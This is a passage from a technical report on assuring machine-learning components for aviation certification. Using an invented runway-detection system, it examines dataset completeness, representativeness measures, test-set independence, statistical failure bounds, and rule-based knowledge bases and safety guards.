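Places where *p* is low are candidates for more data. Stefani and colleagues cite work that found density estimation more scalable than hulls or balls. It still needs many samples, because halving the mean squared error takes roughly 2.4 times as many with one parameter and 16 times as many with twelve. If *h* is too large, the estimate also hides narrow gaps in the data, such as missing samples for the few degrees of sun height at which glare appears.

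Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most. Engineers plot the data along the first two or three of these and look for clusters and empty areas. The calculation takes little computing time, but if twelve parameters vary independently and equally, a two-dimensional plot retains only a sixth of the variation, and a gap in one of the other directions may not show.

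Graph-based analysis works on categories. It starts with all the images, fixes one value, such as snow, then a second, such as twilight, and counts the matching images at each step. When the count falls below a threshold, the program reports the combination and doesn't divide it further. Engineers therefore see "no snow" instead of a hundred combinations that include snow. Each parameter can also be left open, so twelve parameters with five values each give 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, possible patterns. The method can overestimate coverage when images are repetitive, since fifty frames from one snowy approach count as fifty examples.

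Entropy measures how varied the contents of an image are. If *pⱼ* is the share of pixels with brightness *j*, then

*H* = −Σ *pⱼ* log₂ *pⱼ*

A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, and one that uses 256 shades equally has an entropy of 8. Random static scores higher than a clear photograph of a runway, and rearranging an image's pixels does not change its score. EASA lists entropy under representativeness, but it may also reveal complex kinds of image that the data hardly contain. Calculating entropy for each image takes little computation, but calculating it jointly for all twelve parameters again involves the 244 million cells.

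### What MLEAP found

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reviewed more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing. The MLEAP team began with small data sets, moved on to larger ones similar to its aviation cases, and then tried the most relevant methods on the aviation data. The larger sets included ROSE, which has 111,190 photographs of crops and weeds. The aviation data included the ACAS Xu tables and photographs of dents and lightning damage on aircraft. The team also enlarged the damage collection with altered copies of its photographs and compared the results.

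| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | ACAS Xu tables | Regular patterns, with more points for sharper manoeuvres |
| Principal components | Damage photographs | After enlargement, denser points spread over a smaller area |
| Graph-based analysis | Mostly small test sets | Useful for completeness, but dependent on the threshold |
| Entropy | Damage photographs | After enlargement, a reasonable rise for one label, a negligible one for another and an excessive one for a third |
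| Similarity of learned features | Speech | None of four kinds of feature captured meaning |
| Cleanlab, a data-checking tool | 3,659 training photographs of dents | 284 blurry images and 143 near-duplicates |
| Neuron coverage, which records the parts of a network that respond | Damage photographs | No change in the trends after enlargement |

The first result is the most informative because the ACAS Xu tables are complete by construction. The team had expected complete and representative data to produce an even scatter of points. The tables produced a strongly unbalanced pattern, so an uneven plot doesn't prove that data are missing.

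The methods also gave different indications of what enlarging the dataset had done. The team read the denser plot as a gain in completeness and its smaller area as a loss of representativeness, while neuron coverage suggested that the model had learned nothing from the extra images. A simple count showed that the collection had only 28 photographs of lightning damage for training, six for validation and three for testing, which was a more basic problem.

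The MLEAP Consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and found that no method could isolate even a few of them. It described the information from all the methods as "fuzzy" and said it needed rigorous expert analysis. Methods were reasonably advanced for classification but much less so for tasks such as transcribing speech. These findings are the evidence behind EASA's case-by-case approach to completeness.

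Experts choose the bands and thresholds and decide what a hole in a plot means, so they could adjust all three until a data set passes. For the related check on representativeness, EASA wants applicants to set requirements for their methods in advance, to avoid justifying a result after the fact. The runway team should likewise set its bands and minimum counts before the first flight.

### Conditions that nobody listed

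Counting cells and pairs measures coverage of only the parameters that somebody named, so a data set could fill all 244 million cells and still contain no airport with a pale road beside the runway. EASA acknowledges that such parameters may be "too shallow" for images and that nobody can list every possible background.

Recorded data can also be used to check the list of operating conditions. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from research on automated vehicles: the share of the operational design domain that the recorded driving covers, and the share of the recorded driving that fits the engineers' list of scenarios. If the second share is low, the list is incomplete, which checking only the listed scenarios could not reveal. For the runway, however, a picture with an unlisted road would still appear to fit, because its distance, sun height and surface are all valid.

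Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage inside a neural network. A network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and processes images with similar features in similar ways. Developers can look for gaps in the data's coverage of these features, much as they would for named parameters. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* reports that combinatorial coverage predicts classification errors better when a suitable measure of similarity is learned first.

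The evidence for neuron coverage is weaker. *M³-Test* cites an evaluation in which raising neuron coverage did not reliably find more defects, and it judges a set of tests by the failures they expose. MLEAP also tried four measures of how evenly a network's features are spread. One, which compares the network's confidence in its first and second choices, gave a clear result for handwritten digits but not for aircraft damage, perhaps because that task involves finding objects as well as classifying them.

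Learned features can also hide the gaps the team is looking for. If the training images contain no snow, the network may never learn a feature that separates snow from pale concrete, and snowy images will then seem to fall in a well-covered region. Using a network trained on a different and broader collection would reduce this risk. The results would still be hard to act on, because an empty region among features is described only by numbers, whereas an empty cell corresponds to a sun height and distance at which the team can fly to collect images.

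The two approaches work better together. The team can pick out images whose features are far from those of other images and have a pilot and a camera engineer look at them. If many show a road beside the runway, the team can add "parallel road" as a new row in the table and count it like any other condition.

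## Checking that the data are representative, and what a test result then shows

A complete data set can still contain conditions in the wrong proportions. It is representative only if each condition appears as often as it does in operation. Suppose one approach in ten takes place in twilight, and the runway component fails four times as often in twilight as in daylight. A test set with only a few twilight images could be complete and still make the component look safer than it is.

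Under means of compliance DM-07-2, EASA expects the applicant to verify that the data are "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". "Uniformly" here means that every approach flown in service has the same chance of supplying an image, so the data should contain more images of common conditions than of rare ones. "Independently" means that choosing one image doesn't make any other image more likely to be chosen, which isn't true of frames taken from the same film.

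### Where the target distribution comes from

The applicant checks the data against a target, the share of approaches expected in each condition. Stefani and colleagues rank the possible sources for this target. Developers should use real operational data if they have any, otherwise data from a representative simulation, failing that an assumption based on physics, and finally experts or published standards. A parameter with none of these stays marked as undefined until somebody investigates it. Developers also record the source and reasoning for each target.

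The runway team would probably use several sources. Flight recorders could supply the lateral offsets, and the team can calculate the sun's height for every landing in an airline's timetable. It might have to ask pilots about worn runway paint.

Operational data represent only the kind of flying they come from. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe a camera system for small aircraft that Daedalean studied with the FAA. Most of its images show approaches at glide angles of 3.5 to 4.5 degrees, which they give as the most common. The invented system has to work between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees, so these images would be nearly useless for estimating its accuracy, even though they would suit the Daedalean system. Balduzzi and colleagues showed how their data were distributed but did not test that distribution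 against a target. They write that a production-level analysis should first estimate the distribution in service.

### Three measures of fit

EASA names the chi-squared test as one way to check simple parameters such as altitude or time of day. Developers divide the parameter's range into *k* bins and compare the number of images in each bin with the number expected:

χ² = Σ (*Oᵢ* − *n* · *pᵢ*)² / (*n* · *pᵢ*)

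Here *n* is the number of images, *pᵢ* is the target share for bin *i*, and *Oᵢ* is the number of images in that bin. If the images came from the target distribution, χ² would exceed a known threshold only 5% of the time. Developers reject the data if χ² exceeds that threshold.

Suppose the runway team checks 1,000 images against a target for sunlight.

| Condition | Target share | Images expected | Images found |
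|---|---|---|---|
| High sun | 60% | 600 | 640 |
| Low sun | 30% | 300 | 290 |
| Twilight | 10% | 100 | 70 |

χ² = 40²/600 + 10²/300 + 30²/100 = 12.0

The threshold for three bins is 5.99, so the data fail. With only 100 images in the same proportions, χ² would be 1.2 and the data would pass. With a million images it would be 12,000, even though the proportions are equally wrong in every case.

This is why the test rejects almost any very large data set. No real collection matches its target exactly, and with enough data the test detects differences too small to matter. With 1.97 million records, for instance, it would reject a collection in which 50.5% fell to the left of the centreline instead of 50%, because χ² would be 197 against a threshold of 3.84. The test checks whether there is any difference, but a certification authority needs to know how big the difference is. The test also gives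 applicants an incentive to check fewer images, because that is the easiest way to pass.

Cramér's *V* removes the effect of size by dividing by the number of images:

*V* = √(χ² / *n*)

For the runway images, *V* is √(12/1,000), or 0.11, whether the team has a hundred images or a million. The other measure that Stefani and colleagues use is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *pᵢ* · ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

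where *qᵢ* is the share of images found in bin *i*. For the same data,

*D* = 0.6 · ln(0.60/0.64) + 0.3 · ln(0.30/0.29) + 0.1 · ln(0.10/0.07) ≈ 0.007

Both measures are zero only when the shares match exactly. The divergence rises steeply when a bin that should contain images has hardly any, and it is infinite when the bin has none. To avoid this, Stefani and colleagues treat an empty bin as if it held one millionth of the data. The choice matters, because an empty bin with a target share of 1% then adds 0.09 to the divergence, but would add 0.16 if they had chosen one billionth.

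EASA sets no limits for either measure, so Stefani and colleagues proposed their own.

| Rating | Divergence | Cramér's *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

They describe these limits as engineering guidance, but the two scales are inconsistent. When the differences are small, the divergence *D* is roughly *V*²/2, so a *V* of 0.40, which counts as a fail, corresponds to a *D* of about 0.08, which counts as good. An applicant who could choose between them would choose the divergence because it is more lenient here.

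### A trial on collision-avoidance data

Stefani and colleagues tried these measures on 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations of the simplified vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems. Nobody had designed the simulations to be representative, so this trial, like their check on completeness, tests the method more than the data.

They had no operational records to compare with and set the target distributions by expert judgement. They chose a normal distribution (a bell curve) for the aircraft's own vertical speed because aircraft seldom climb or descend at extreme rates. For the time to closest approach, they chose a uniform distribution because a simulator that records an encounter at regular intervals produces about the same number of rows for each second.

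The chi-squared test rejected every parameter, even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. Changing the number of bins didn't help, so the researchers dropped the test and reported the other two measures. The last column of the table is a recalculation, explained below.

| Parameter | Target | Bins with data | Divergence | *V* as published | *V* recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
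| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) | 1.67 (fail) |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) | 2.35 (fail) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) | 0.01 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: distance to the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.21 (moderate) |
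| Horizontal: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) | 2.77 (fail) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) | 5.54 (fail) |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.04 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) | Unclear |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) | 0.06 (excellent) |

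The relative altitude row best shows what a reviewer would miss by looking only at the share of bins with data. The data reach almost 90% of the bins, but most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads across 2,800 feet in each direction.

The target may be partly at fault. Stefani and colleagues accept that realistic encounters cluster at small differences in altitude, and that their broad bell curve contributed to the poor ratings. A failed test therefore shows that the data do not match the target, and somebody still has to work out which is wrong. Recordings of real encounters would help.

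### An error in the published figures

The published values of *V* are hard to reconcile with the paper's own formula. For relative altitude, *V* is 0.168, so χ²/*n* is 0.168², or 0.028. An empty bin adds its whole target share to that figure, so the empty bins could hold at most 2.8% of the target. Empty bins are also what raises the divergence most for a given *V*. At one millionth each, they can add at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, times their target share:

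0.028 × 13.8 ≈ 0.4

The paper reports 1.04, which is impossible if both figures describe the same data and follow the published formulas.

The vertical time to closest approach gives a second reason for doubt. With 1.97 million rows, a *V* of 0.0013 would mean a χ² of about 3. With 100 bins, chance alone produces a χ² of about 99, and the test rejects only above 123. Yet the paper reports that the test decisively rejected this parameter.

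The researchers' program probably also divided by the number of bins minus one before taking the square root. They describe *V* as normalised by "the sample size and the degrees of freedom", and the degrees of freedom are the number of bins minus one. Multiplying the published values by √99 undoes that extra division and gives the last column of the table. The recalculated figures for distance and for the horizontal time to closest approach fit their divergences well.

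The explanation doesn't account for everything. The researchers used 20 bins for the other aircraft's speed, and the result fits neither version of the formula. A coverage of 89.65% also can't come from 100 bins, since each bin would count for exactly 1%. Only the original data and program could settle the matter.

If the recalculation is right, the two measures agree much better than Stefani and colleagues suggest. They argue that the divergence exaggerates the effect of empty bins and that *V* is milder, but relative altitude, vertical speed and bearing would fail on both. The verdict on those parameters wouldn't change, because the researchers' rule requires data in every bin before either measure counts. The verdict on distance could change. Distance has data in every bin and is rated excellent on both published measures, but its *V* would become moderate, and the paper's suggested minimum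 is "good". The recalculation doesn't affect the case against chi-squared, which doesn't depend on these figures.

The method also checks only one parameter at a time. Suppose 20% of approaches have rain, 10% are at twilight, and 4% have both. A data set could have the right shares of rain and twilight but almost no images with both, and every parameter would still get an excellent rating. Checking pairs of parameters for coverage would show whether the combination appears at all, but not whether it appears often enough. The runway team could apply the same formulas to pairs, with one bin for each combination, if it had enough independent approaches to fill the bins.

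### Representativeness of whole images

A few named parameters can't capture everything in an image, so EASA also describes a distribution discriminator, a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that the set comes from the intended distribution. The function has to return a high probability for data sets from that distribution and a low one for others. EASA leaves open how developers build it. They can test it with unlabelled images, which are much cheaper than labelled ones.

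One way to build such a function would be to train a classifier to distinguish the test images from a new sample of images recorded in service. If its accuracy is no better than chance, it has detected no difference between the two sets. If it does better, the team can look at the images it found easiest to tell apart and might find, for example, that all the test flights took place in summer.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested a related idea, a score that measures how unfamiliar a single image is. One of their networks locates the edges of a runway in a cropped picture, so they collected crops that an earlier stage had mistaken for runways. At their chosen threshold, the score accepted about 96% of the genuine runway pictures, and nearly 99% of the pictures it accepted were genuine. The genuine pictures it rejected showed runways that were hard to see, very distant or very close.

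Those are good results, but for an easier problem. A score for single images can't detect wrong proportions, because every picture in a summer-only collection may look familiar. The second of EASA's two conditions also depends on which unsuitable examples the developers think to try, since a function that detects missing runways may not detect images from the wrong camera.

### Keeping the test images separate

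Representative test images are little use if the component was trained on them. EASA's DM-07-5 requires that the test set of a safety-related application share no data points with the training and validation sets.

For video, requiring that the training and test sets share no data point is a weak condition. At 100 knots and ten images a second, an aeroplane moves only about five metres between frames, so consecutive frames are very similar. A team could put odd-numbered frames in the training set and even-numbered ones in the test set without sharing an image, and the test would mostly measure how well the model had memorised its training images. The runway team's requirement that no airport supply images to more than one set is much stronger.

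Balduzzi and colleagues' results support that stricter rule. Their validation set combined new approaches to runways in the training data with approaches to runways outside it, and the runways outside it accounted for most of the systematic error. They excluded one runway when calculating performance guarantees because its errors would have shifted the estimated glide slope up or down. They thought too little training data was the likely cause. Their guarantee therefore covers new runways only if none of them produces the same kind of error as the excluded one.

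They also recommend that a separate team build the test set from the written requirements. If the two teams produce noticeably different images, the requirements were probably ambiguous.

Repeated use spoils a test set too. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, allow developers to test several models on the same set only under careful control. Suppose a team has 20 models, each of which fails on 1% of approaches, and a test set of 300 approaches. Any one model has a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

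0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the models fail on unrelated approaches, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes the test without a failure. A team that reported only that model would have a perfect score, even though the model is no better than the others.

### What a test without failures supports

Suppose the test set is representative, the team uses it once, and the component makes no errors. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

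(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. The runway component must not mislead the crew in more than one approach in 100,000, so the team would need 300,000 approaches without a misleading display. At three minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of film, and each misleading display would make the test longer.

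| Misleading displays in the test | Approaches needed to support one in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

The other requirement, that the component find a visible runway in 999 out of 1,000 approaches, is much easier to test, because about 3,000 approaches without a failure are enough.

The number of images can make a test look far larger than it is. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images at six a second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 people would need about six weeks to label them. If all the images were independent, a test with no errors would put an upper bound of three in a million on the error rate.

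But in Balduzzi and colleagues' system, errors remained correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images, so a million images are equivalent to about 56,000 independent ones, and the limit rises to one in about 18,500. They calculated their own guarantees as if a million images were independent, but noted that a full analysis would have to deal with the correlation. Allowing for it would make their margins about four times as wide. For example, they place one average error between 0.255 and 0.313, in units of the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, and the corrected range would be roughly 0.16 to 0.41.

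The runway requirement is set per approach, which reduces the number again. Forty-six hours contain about 920 three-minute approaches, enough to support a limit of about one failure in 300. Approaches to the same runway aren't fully independent either, because a confusing road beside it may cause trouble every time. If the team tests 40 randomly chosen airports and finds no trouble, up to 7% of all airports could still cause trouble. More flights to the same 40 airports would not lower that figure.

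Simulating a network's errors lets a team test as many approaches as it likes without new images. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how their network's errors were distributed, then added random errors from that distribution to simulated approaches and calculated the effect on the guidance. They assumed that the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from frame to frame. The measured errors fitted the curve well in the middle but less well at the extremes. A failure that happens once in 100,000 approaches will probably come from the extremes, so the method is better suited to estimating typical accuracy than rare failures.

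### Allowing for a test set that doesn't match

Neither the divergence nor *V* shows how much a mismatch could affect a safety claim. A simpler calculation does. If no condition is more than *c* times as common in service as in the test set, the failure rate in service can be at most *c* times the rate in the test:

*p* (service) ≤ *c* · *p* (test)

In the earlier example, twilight had a target share of 10% but made up only 7% of the images, so *c* is 1.43. A test that supports a limit of one failure in 100,000 would then support only one in 70,000. Developers can allow for this by testing longer. They can also measure the failure rate in each condition separately and combine the rates using the target shares, which lets them deliberately include extra twilight approaches.

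The calculation requires the images within each condition to be typical of that condition, and it can't account for a condition missing from both the target and the test set. Cima and colleagues likewise say that any guarantee of this kind depends on the crucial assumption that developers have identified the operating conditions correctly and sampled the data sets properly.

### EASA's generalisation bound

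For the generalisation bounds in objective LM-04, EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory that uses only the training data. It limits the gap between a model's error in training and its error in service:

gap < √( ( *d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*) ) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and *d* is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that this type of model can fit however the yes-or-no labels are assigned. If a model could fit any labels, including random ones, then fitting the correct ones gives no assurance that it will be right on new examples.

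For a neural network, the VC dimension is often at least as large as the number of parameters. The table uses a *δ* of 5% and compares a simple model with a network whose VC dimension is ten million. A gap of 0.01 means the error rate in service could be one percentage point higher than in training.

| Training examples | Gap, simple model (*d* = 10) | Gap, large network (*d* = 10 million) |
|---|---|---|
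| 1 million | 0.011 | No usable result |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| 10 billion | 0.00015 | 0.09 |
| 1 trillion | 0.00002 | 0.011 |

With 100 million images, the bound allows a network that made no errors in training to be wrong more than half the time in service. The runway team would need a trillion images to bring the gap down to about one percentage point, and one camera taking ten images a second would need more than 3,000 years to record them. Even a gap of one percentage point is far too large for a component that is allowed to mislead the crew no more than once in 100,000 approaches.

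The formula is loose because it covers the worst model that training could have produced, on the least favourable data. In practice, large networks do much better. Researchers have found tighter bounds, for example by showing that a trained network still works after heavy compression, which suggests that it is simpler than its number of parameters implies. But one such bound, which Balduzzi and colleagues cite, guarantees little more than 5% accuracy on ImageNet for a network that achieved 65% on the validation images.

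EASA therefore allows applicants to calculate a bound from test data instead. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, because the network didn't learn from the test images. For an error rate, a standard version is

gap < √( ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*) )

where *n* is now the number of independent test samples. With a million of them, the gap is about 0.001, and the rule of three gives a tighter limit still when there are no failures. The drawback is the cost of the test set.

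Balduzzi and colleagues would use both kinds of bound, because a good test result shows that a model generalises but not why. They suggest using the training-based kind to check whether a network is needlessly complex. But the MLEAP Consortium warns that some such measures, based on the size of a network's parameters, are negatively correlated with generalisation. A team that chose between networks by their score on one of these measures could pick the one that does worse on new runways.

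## Knowledge bases and rules as a description of behaviour

A reviewer can work out what a component will do in a particular case from a written rule, but not from a bound on its error rate. A knowledge base is a set of such rules and facts. Engineers can use one in place of a learned component, to guide the component's training, or to check its output.

### What EASA counts as knowledge

EASA's 2023 roadmap refers to knowledge as well as data because it covers expert systems and hybrid AI. In a hybrid system for detecting runways, a neural network might find the runway's corners and a set of rules might decide whether to show guidance to the crew. EASA also warns that bias can enter through a knowledge base. For example, pilots who fly only to large airports may write rules that fail at small ones.

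In 2023 EASA classed search and optimisation as statistical methods. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (November 2025), Waller presented a version of the categories that drops the statistical one and puts both methods under knowledge-based AI. A program that searches for the best diversion airport would then count as knowledge-based, even if nobody had written an if-then rule for it.

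EASA distinguishes knowledge-based systems from ordinary programs with hand-written rules. As *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains, a reasoning engine draws inferences from the knowledge base, so some of the system's behaviour isn't written down. For example, one rule might allow guidance to any runway in the airport database. If someone adds a closed runway to the database so that it appears on the crew's map, the engine will infer that guidance to that runway is allowed, although nobody wrote or approved that conclusion.

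### Three rules and eight cases

The runway team could write rules for when to show guidance, based on three yes-or-no conditions: whether the component reports a runway, whether the marked strip has the right width for its distance, and whether its position agrees with satellite navigation. An engineer might begin with these rules:

- Rule A: if the component reports no runway, withdraw the guidance.
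- Rule B: if it reports a runway and the width fits, show the guidance.
- Rule C: if it reports a runway and the position disagrees, withdraw the guidance.

All three look sensible. Three yes-or-no conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations, so a program can list every case and the rules that apply to it.

| Runway reported | Width fits | Position agrees | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
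| No | No | No | A | Withdraw |
| No | No | Yes | A | Withdraw |
| No | Yes | No | A | Withdraw |
| No | Yes | Yes | A | Withdraw |
| Yes | No | No | C | Withdraw |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | Missing rule |
| Yes | Yes | No | B and C | Conflict |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | B | Show |

The rules are complete if at least one applies in every case, and consistent if no case leads to two different results. Together, these conditions require exactly one result for every case *s*:

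| { result of *r* : rule *r* applies in *s* } | = 1

The conflict arises when the component finds a strip of the right width in the wrong place, which could well be a parallel runway. The team would probably add "and the position agrees" to rule B, so the system withdraws the guidance in that case.

The missing case is harder to settle, because a strip in the right place with the wrong width could be the correct runway with snow over its edges, or the database could be out of date. Withdrawing the guidance is the cautious choice, but the crew would then lose it in snow, when they may want it most. Whichever rule the team adds is a derived requirement.

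Christensen and colleagues point out that no finite test set can certify a network over a large input space. Here the whole input space is eight cases, so a reviewer can check them all in a minute. Twenty conditions would give about a million cases, which a computer could still check easily, but forty would give more than a trillion.

A program can find conflicts without listing the cases. Two rules of this simple kind can apply together unless one requires a condition that the other forbids, so the program only has to compare rules in pairs. For 1,000 rules, that is 499,500 comparisons. Missing rules are harder to find because the program has to show that the rules together cover every case.

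### Checking the rules of a cancer adviser

The method comes from medicine. In the early 1980s, researchers at Stanford University were building ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on chemotherapy. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules.

The program grouped the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one treatment plan. For each group, it made a table of the possible combinations of conditions and looked for conflicts and missing rules. It also looked for redundant rules, which give the same result in the same situation, and for rules that a more general rule already covers.

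Redundancy can lead to conflicts, because a later editor may change one copy of a rule and forget the other. If a system adds up evidence from several rules, redundancy may also make it count the same evidence twice.

The program assumed that every combination needed a rule, but some combinations can't occur, so a medical expert had to decide whether each reported gap was real. The runway table has the same problem, because an unreported strip has no width to check. Rule A happens to cover those rows, but a different set of rules might leave them empty and produce four false alarms.

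Such a check also does not show whether the rules are medically correct. If every rule prescribed twice the proper dose, the table could still have no gaps or conflicts.

### Ontologies

Rules refer to things such as runways, and an ontology defines what those things are and how they can relate to each other. Unlike the taxonomies of driving conditions, it states relations and restrictions that a program can reason with. An ontology for the runway component might include these statements:

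- Every runway and every taxiway is a paved strip.
- No strip is both a runway and a taxiway.
- A road, a taxiway or another runway may run parallel to a runway.
- Every runway has a threshold at each end of its tarmac.

The third statement leads to a data requirement. A neighbour can be any of three kinds, to the left or right of the runway, and paler or darker than it. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of scene, and the team can require images of each. These include the pale road beside the runway, which had no row in the table of operating conditions.

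The fourth statement is wrong, because some runways have a displaced threshold partway along the tarmac. When a labeller tries to describe the first such runway, they find no suitable term in the ontology, or a reasoning program reports a contradiction. Either result exposes a missing concept, but only if the images include such a runway.

Gaps in the records are easier to miss. The usual web standard for ontologies treats an absent fact as unknown, not false. If a runway's record lists no threshold, the reasoning program treats the threshold as existing but unrecorded and doesn't report the gap, so the team needs a separate check for missing entries.

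Researchers have used ontologies mostly for road traffic. *Ontology Based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2018) organises knowledge about German motorways into five layers: the road, its signs and markings, temporary changes such as roadworks, vehicles and other objects, and the weather. A program then combines the elements into descriptions of traffic scenes. The program can produce scenes that experts wouldn't have thought of, but only from elements they put into the layers.

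For *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 logical requirements relating the 41 labels in a collection of street videos. The labels describe road users, their actions and their locations, and one requirement is that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. The researchers used the requirements to test what six up-to-date networks had learned from the videos, and more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one requirement.

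That figure counts every kind of violation, from a trivial omission to an impossible traffic light, so it doesn't measure danger. It shows that the networks had not learned, from examples alone, facts that any driver could state. The researchers then added the requirements to training and corrected the remaining violations in the output, which made the predictions compliant and improved accuracy. A compliant prediction can still be false, since a network that reports a red light as green, and only green, satisfies the traffic-light rule.

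### Building knowledge into training

The usual way to train a network on a rule is to add a penalty for breaking it to the loss:

total loss = L(*θ*) + *λ* · penalty

The number *λ* sets the weight of the rule relative to the labels. The rule may be a logical requirement, a physical law or a geometric relation. KI Wissen, a German research project on automated driving, worked on such methods and on ways to check whether a network's output conforms to human knowledge.

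For the runway component, the penalty could be the squared difference between the marked strip's width in the image and the width that geometry predicts. That helps only if the knowledge is right. Suppose the database lists a 45-metre runway as 23 metres wide. From 3,000 metres away, the labels show a strip 43 pixels wide and the rule demands 22. If the loss on the labels is also a squared difference in width, the network does best with a width *w* of

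*w* = (43 + 22*λ*) / (1 + *λ*)

With *λ* at 0.1, that is 41 pixels. With *λ* at 1, it is 32.5 pixels, which is wrong by either standard.

Even correct knowledge can have drawbacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on the principle that a barely visible change to a picture shouldn't change the answer. Before each training step, a program searched for small changes that would make the network's error as large as possible, and the network then trained on the altered pictures. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

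| | Ordinary training | Training with the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pictures altered to cause errors | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 95.2% | 87.3% |

The gain is large, but errors on unaltered pictures rose from about one in twenty to one in eight. The search took seven steps for each training step, so training needed roughly eight times the computation. The trained network still often broke the principle, because a penalty or an altered example only influences training. A team that needs a rule to hold every time has to enforce it on the output.

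### Guarding the output with rules

The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space industry's standards body, treats an AI function as one part of a hybrid system that may also contain ordinary programs and symbolic AI. It recommends a "safety cage", in which other processes run in parallel with the learned function and keep the system away from catastrophic states. Warning states between the safe and catastrophic regions give the system time to react. ECSS excludes software in its most critical category, even when there is a cage.

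The handbook cites an early railway example, the safety-bag expert system in the Elektra interlocking, which Klein described in 1991. An interlocking prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes for trains. In Elektra, one program works out the commands for points and signals, and a separately developed set of rules checks that each command is safe.

A guard for the runway component could use the physics of flight. The invented camera has 50 pixels per degree and takes ten images a second. If the aeroplane's nose turns at no more than three degrees a second, a distant runway can move sideways by only about 15 pixels between images. A taxiway 200 metres to the side of the runway and 3,000 metres away appears about 190 pixels from it. A rule that rejects jumps of more than 20 pixels would therefore detect a switch from the runway to the taxiway. The rule would not detect the error if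 the component identified the taxiway as the runway from the first image, because the position would not jump.

Guards also reject good answers. Suppose the component would mislead the crew in 10 of 10,000 approaches, and a set of rules catches nine of these but wrongly withdraws the guidance in 200 others. The guidance is much safer, but the team fails its other requirement of finding a visible runway in 999 of 1,000 approaches. Developers can loosen the threshold, but the guard then catches fewer errors. The safety nets for collision avoidance avoid this trade-off only because a table already gives the right answer in every case.

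### The evidence EASA asks for

Applicants with knowledge-based systems have little official guidance so far, because only the proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper covers such systems. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA said it would need to extend its assurance methods for these systems, and left the governance of knowledge and data to the third issue.

The proposed issue introduces assurance for logic- and knowledge-based AI as a counterpart to learning assurance. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA would look for evidence that the knowledge base, like a training set, is correct, complete and representative. EASA also accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a reasoning or learning system. The eight-case table is an exception because it is small enough to check every case.

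Correctness and completeness apply to rules in much the same way as to data. The runway team could record a source for each rule, have pilots review the rules, and supply the table of cases. How representativeness applies is less obvious, because a knowledge base contains one rule for a situation whether it is common or rare. To assess it, the team could replay recorded approaches and count how often each rule applies. If none of 5,000 approaches triggers a rule, the team has no operational evidence about that rule and would have to test it in simulation.

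### Whether rules restore a readable specification

Supporters of knowledge-based AI expect it to make approval easier. *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) surveys systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning and argues that they could give the FAA a certifiable framework, although it calls the approach "promising yet still exploratory" for modelling demand. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026) describes two companies that are combining explainable AI with machine-readable traffic laws.

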